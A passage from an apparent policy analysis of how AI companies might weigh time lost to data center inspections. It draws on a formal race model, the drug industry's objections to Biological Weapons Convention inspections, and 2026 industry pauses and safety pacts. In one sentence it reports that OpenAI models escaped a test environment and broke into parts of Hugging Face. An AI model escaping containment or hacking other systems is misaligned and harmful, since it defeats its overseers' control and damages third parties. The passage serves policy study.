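The bottom row is roughly the gap between the United States and China. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. One inspection would hardly affect that gap, but a year of one-sided monthly freezes would remove almost a quarter of it.

The top rows probably describe the leading American companies better, since a single release can change which of them is ahead. When OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said the model surpassed Anthropic's most advanced ones, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). When rivals are this close, even one four-day stop could decide which company releases a model first, though that company might lead only until the next release.

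Firms already lose different amounts of training time to ordinary failures and restarts. Over a 90-day run, these would take almost 9 days at Llama 3's effective training time and 2.7 days at ByteDance's best. The difference of about six days is longer than the delay from one frozen cluster.

The method of inspection matters more than the number of visits. If inspectors examined racks in turn, as in the example of a 96-hour visit, 12 visits would delay a firm's training by about 12 hours a year. Even if its rival lost no time, the firm would lose less than 4% of a two-week lead. Lost time is therefore a serious objection mainly when inspectors often stop whole clusters and treat competitors unequally.

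A cloud provider that rents clusters to several AI companies isn't in the race itself. It would care about refunds and repair costs, but it has less reason to care which customer finishes first.

### A formal model of the race

The standard formal version of the race argument comes from three researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. Their model has several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is

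score = c − s

The team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.4, its AI has a 40% chance of working as intended and a 60% chance of causing a disaster. Precautions slow a team down, so each team has a reason to take fewer.

The teams also differ in how much they mind losing. The model measures this as enmity, e, which runs from 0, where a team doesn't care who builds the AI, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

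When every team knows the others' capabilities, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level depends on its lead over the second:

leader's safety = (leader's capability − second team's capability) ÷ e

The result can't exceed 1. At e = 1, the leader is as careful as it can be while still beating a rival that takes no precautions.

The model doesn't include inspections, but treating lost time as lost capability is a simple way to add them. Suppose e = 1, the leader has a capability of 0.9, the second team has 0.5, and an inspection lowers the inspected team's capability by 0.1.

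| Who is inspected | Leader's capability | Second team's capability | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Both | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Only the leader | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 70% |
| Only the second team | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |

Inspecting both teams changes nothing, which supports the reply that equal delays are harmless. Inspecting only the leader makes a disaster more likely, because the leader protects its smaller lead by taking fewer precautions. A real firm might similarly let inspectors in rather than refuse them, lose four days, and then cut four days of safety testing to release its model on time.

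In the model, inspections could also help or harm in ways unrelated to time. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance of disaster is 50% if nobody knows how capable any team is and 67% if everybody knows. Inspectors who revealed each firm's progress could therefore make the race more dangerous, so it would be safer to publish the hours each firm lost than what inspectors saw. But if enmity fell from 1 to 0.5, the 67% would drop to 42%, so an agreement that made rivals less afraid of each other might reduce the danger by more than its inspections increased it.

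Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that they left out several complications. Teams in the model don't have partial or uncertain information about one another, they all feel the same enmity, and they jump straight to their final choices instead of reacting over time. The model also has a single finish line and one winner, whereas AI companies release new systems every few months and several of the companies earn money. It doesn't measure anything in days, so it can't show whether four days is a lot. Most importantly for inspections, a team can choose only how careful to be. It can't refuse inspectors, so the model can't show that a firm would.

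### What drug companies objected to

A better test is how an industry behaved when governments proposed to inspect it. The Biological Weapons Convention has banned germ weapons since 1975 but has no inspections. From 1995 to 2001, its members negotiated a protocol that would have added them. The protocol would have affected drug companies because the equipment that grows microbes for vaccines can also grow them for weapons. The United States, whose drug industry had lobbied for weaker inspections, rejected the draft on July 25, 2001.

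The industry's main lobby, the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), accepted challenge inspections if there was evidence of a violation, but opposed routine visits. It gave its reasons in a 1996 statement and a later white paper, both of which Tucker (1998) summarizes in *Strengthening the BWC*. Its reasons also appear in an essay by a PhRMA official, Woollett (1998), *Industry's Role, Concerns, and Interests in the Negotiation of a BWC Compliance Protocol*, in a July 1998 position paper, and in an August 2000 paper it wrote with the Federation of American Scientists, a supporter of routine visits.

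Here are the reasons ranked by how often and how early they come in those five documents:

| Rank | Reason | What companies feared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Trade secrets | Inspectors could learn about production methods or proprietary microbes |
| 2 | Reputation | A visit or a false accusation could link a company to germ weapons |
| 3 | Cost | New regulations would be expensive and could raise the price of medicines |
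| 4 | Little benefit | Visits to declared plants would be unlikely to catch anyone |

Four of the five documents put trade secrets first. The fifth, the white paper, first argues that visits would be unlikely to detect or deter cheating, then mentions "significant costs to the facility". That phrase could include lost production, but none of the five names lost production time as a reason.

The sums at stake help explain the ranking. Tucker reports that the DNA sequences in the engineered microbe that makes human insulin are worth more than $1 billion. An official of the Biotechnology Industry Organization, another trade group, told Lisa Seachrist of the trade publication BioWorld that industrial espionage "is always an issue" with inspectors on site. Chemical companies had worried about trade secrets too, but drug companies spend far more on research for each product.

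Some industry officials even suggested that the proposed visits were too easy on companies. They said a cheat would have plenty of notice before a routine visit and could clean up by flushing the pipes with bleach, according to another article by Seachrist.

Visits under the draft protocol would have taken little time. Four inspectors would have given two weeks' notice and stayed for two days, according to CSIS's *Resuscitating the Bioweapons Ban* (2004). Sweden had proposed 50 random visits a year worldwide, ten of them in the group of Western countries. At two days each, those ten visits would have taken 20 days a year across the group's entire industry.

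CSIS, a Washington think tank, also asked more than a dozen scientists and managers with long careers in the drug industry how they would design an inspection. They wanted six to eight inspectors to stay for about five days, with only a week's notice. The draft allowed two hours for the first tour of a plant, but they wanted at least a day.

| | Draft protocol | Industry scientists' plan |
|---|---|---|
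| Notice | 2 weeks | 1 week |
| Inspectors | 4 | 6 to 8 |
| Length of visit | 2 days | About 5 days |
| First tour | 2 hours | At least 1 day |

Amy Smithson, the report's author, recalls in BWPP's *Civil society preparations for the 7th BWC Review Conference 2011* (2011) that the scientists gave the draft a "D" for being too weak. They were used to stricter inspections by the Food and Drug Administration, whose officials can arrive at an American drug plant without notice, look anywhere and stay as long as they need. But the scientists spoke for themselves, and their employers might have been less willing to lose production time.

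It isn't clear how much the industry's opposition mattered. The chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, said that the draft would not make the treaty easier to verify and would put national security and business secrets at risk. He denied that lobbying by drug companies had decided the matter, according to USINFO (2001). The US government also feared that the protocol would weaken controls on exports of equipment that could make weapons. In *Allergic Reaction*, Rosenberg, a supporter of the protocol, accuses American officials of encouraging industry criticism and hiding their own objections behind it. By mid-2001, the industry's lobby groups were keeping quiet about the draft.

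Companies' attitudes also depended on how governments treated them. European drug companies, often branches of the same multinationals, worked with their governments on policies that supported the protocol, according to Rosenberg. The American chemical industry had advised negotiators on the chemical treaty from 1978 and later gave it "unqualified support". By contrast, the White House didn't consult PhRMA while developing its 1998 proposals. A badly handled Russian visit to a Pfizer plant in Indiana in 1994 had already made companies wary.

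*Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States*, an August 2000 paper by Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues, hints at what might have persuaded companies to accept inspections. It asks for a law that would let each site's manager decide what inspectors could see. It also asks that owners help prepare declarations and comment on proposed inspectors. These requests all protect information, and none limits the hours inspectors may spend on site.

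Drug companies are an imperfect guide to AI companies because drugs take much longer to develop. A medicine typically takes more than ten years, so a two-day stop would use about 0.05% of the development time, while a four-day stop would use 4.4% of a 90-day training run. AI companies therefore have more reason to object to lost time, but they also have secrets to protect, since a stolen copy of a finished model could quickly give a competitor the results of months of work.

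### What AI companies have done under pressure

AI companies have sometimes put speed ahead of caution. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for testing some models from months to days. That month, OpenAI also revised its safety policy to let it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective.

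That clause is effectively about delay relative to competitors. OpenAI was willing to accept the burden of its safeguards as long as its competitors accepted a similar one. An AI company might likewise accept inspections only if its rivals face them too.

In 2026, OpenAI slowed its model development without waiting for its rivals to do the same. In July, its models escaped from a test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused much of its model development for two weeks, Deepa Seetharaman reported for Reuters on September 1. The pause covered reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, according to the technology site TechSpot. OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and suspended research in which its most advanced models could run code or use the internet.

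Anthropic said it didn't need to pause, because its own safeguards were strong enough. The pause therefore delayed the work OpenAI stopped by up to 14 days relative to Anthropic, as long as three and a half four-day inspections. On September 3, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra and said it was ahead of Anthropic. OpenAI's claim about its own model doesn't establish who was ahead, but the two-week pause evidently didn't put the company out of the race.

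OpenAI slowed down again a few weeks later. Reuters reported in September 2026, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that the company had dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and wrote that month in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

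These decisions show that a leading firm will sometimes accept a delay its rivals don't share, but they are weak evidence that it would accept one caused by inspectors. OpenAI decided when to stop, which machines to stop and when to start again. It could move idle machines to other work, and no outsider had to enter the building. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI would also have lost more researchers without the pause. An inspection imposed from outside might bring none of these advantages.

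Freedman also expected market pressure to affect how long such pauses last. A company that can end a pause may do so when a competitor gets close, but it couldn't end an inspection for that reason.

### Asking to be slowed down

Some AI company leaders want an outside body to set the pace. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter to the US government. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories ask for an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" to pace AI development, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. OpenAI endorsed the aim as a company, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

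OpenAI has since promised to advocate international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Pachocki, who wrote in September that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who understands what is at stake.

The letter fits the idea of relative delay. Its signatories are worried about competition, and their answer is a slowdown that applies to everyone. But supporting better tools in general is easier than letting a foreign inspector into a server room. The letter doesn't commit any company to accept a particular kind of inspection, and some companies may prefer a distant international agreement to a national law next year.

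On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of leading technology companies announced voluntary safety commitments in a White House accord. Independent auditors would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The companies also promised to try to stop their AI tools from hacking into other systems.

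The accord had no dates at first. In early December, the six signatories, Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and SpaceX, agreed to the following, as Stan reported:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor the safety of models |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
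| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The auditors have no set date to finish. Even if every company meets its deadlines, the accord will reveal little about companies' attitudes to lost time. An auditor can test a model by sending it questions, which uses a few of the machines that serve users, and can study documents without stopping any machine. Each company hires its own auditor and can presumably negotiate what the auditor sees. An international inspectorate would choose its own staff, some of them from rival countries, and might want to open servers or cut into network cables.

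Companies that agreed in the accord to let outsiders assess their models can't easily argue that all outside scrutiny would ruin them. They could still argue, perhaps correctly, that inspectors in their data centers would delay them more than model assessments do.

None of these statements and decisions by AI companies is about data center inspections. They show that the companies care about falling behind, but not that any of them would refuse inspections because of downtime.

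Daley gives a reason to expect that other objections would matter more than lost time. In 1963, the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered three. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed left out underground tests, which inspectors would have had to check. They were arguing about how much uncertainty each could accept and how much spying inspections would allow. Four more visits a year would hardly have interrupted either country's work. The United States and China could likewise argue over the number of data center inspections when their main concern is secrets.

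### If the alternative is a shutdown

The comparison so far assumes that a cluster would keep running without inspections. Under some proposed agreements, such as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a cluster would have to stay off unless inspectors could verify its use. Monitoring would then give the operator some working time it would otherwise lose.

The difference is large. The figures below are for a cluster of 100,000 accelerators over one year. They use the B200 rental price of $9.52 an hour and the inspection losses from the 96-hour example.

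| Arrangement | Time lost in a year | Value of lost time |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster stays off | 100% | $8.3 billion |
| Monthly inspections that stop the whole cluster | 13.5% | $1.1 billion |
| Monthly inspections that take racks in turn | 0.2% | $14 million |

Even the most disruptive inspections would give the operator back more than 86% of the year. The operator might not earn the full rental value of that time, since the agreement would permit only some kinds of work, such as serving approved models. But it would probably still ask inspectors to come sooner.

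A shutdown would also make monitoring equipment cheaper to install. Turning off an entire cluster that would otherwise be working to fit network taps would cost $914 million in lost time. If an agreement had already stopped the cluster, fitting the taps would add downtime only if it delayed the restart. Technicians could connect one group of 256 accelerators at a time, and each group could begin serving users as soon as its taps worked.

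A firm could fairly reply that inspections look like a small burden only because the agreement makes every alternative worse. The comparison also matters only if a pause is likely. As of early December 2026, no agreement requires any cluster to stop, so a firm that refused inspections would lose nothing. Even if a shutdown became a credible threat, the firm would probably lobby against it before accepting inspections.

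Its credibility depends partly on politics. In a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll reported by The Straits Times, 55% of respondents said it would be good to slow AI development, and 73% worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm. That month, in a statement from the New York State Assembly (2026), the legislators behind three state AI safety laws called on the leading companies to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately.

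### When delay is welcome

For people who want AI development to slow down, days lost to inspections may be a benefit. The legislators argue that safety research needs to get ahead of work on more capable systems. If inspections delayed every leading company by 48 days a year, safety researchers would have 48 more days before each new generation of models arrived.

Inspections would be a clumsy way to gain that time, because freezing a cluster stops safety experiments and service to users as well as the training of more capable models. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argues that the point of pacing is to give companies enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, not to impose a fixed delay, Axios reported. A rule that a model must pass certain tests before release would do that directly, with the longest delays for the models that needed the most work.

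Even supporters of a slowdown have reason to care whether inspections delay some companies more than others. If inspections held back only the companies that cooperated, a less careful competitor could catch up. The next powerful model might then arrive as soon as it would have without inspections, but from a company with weaker safeguards.
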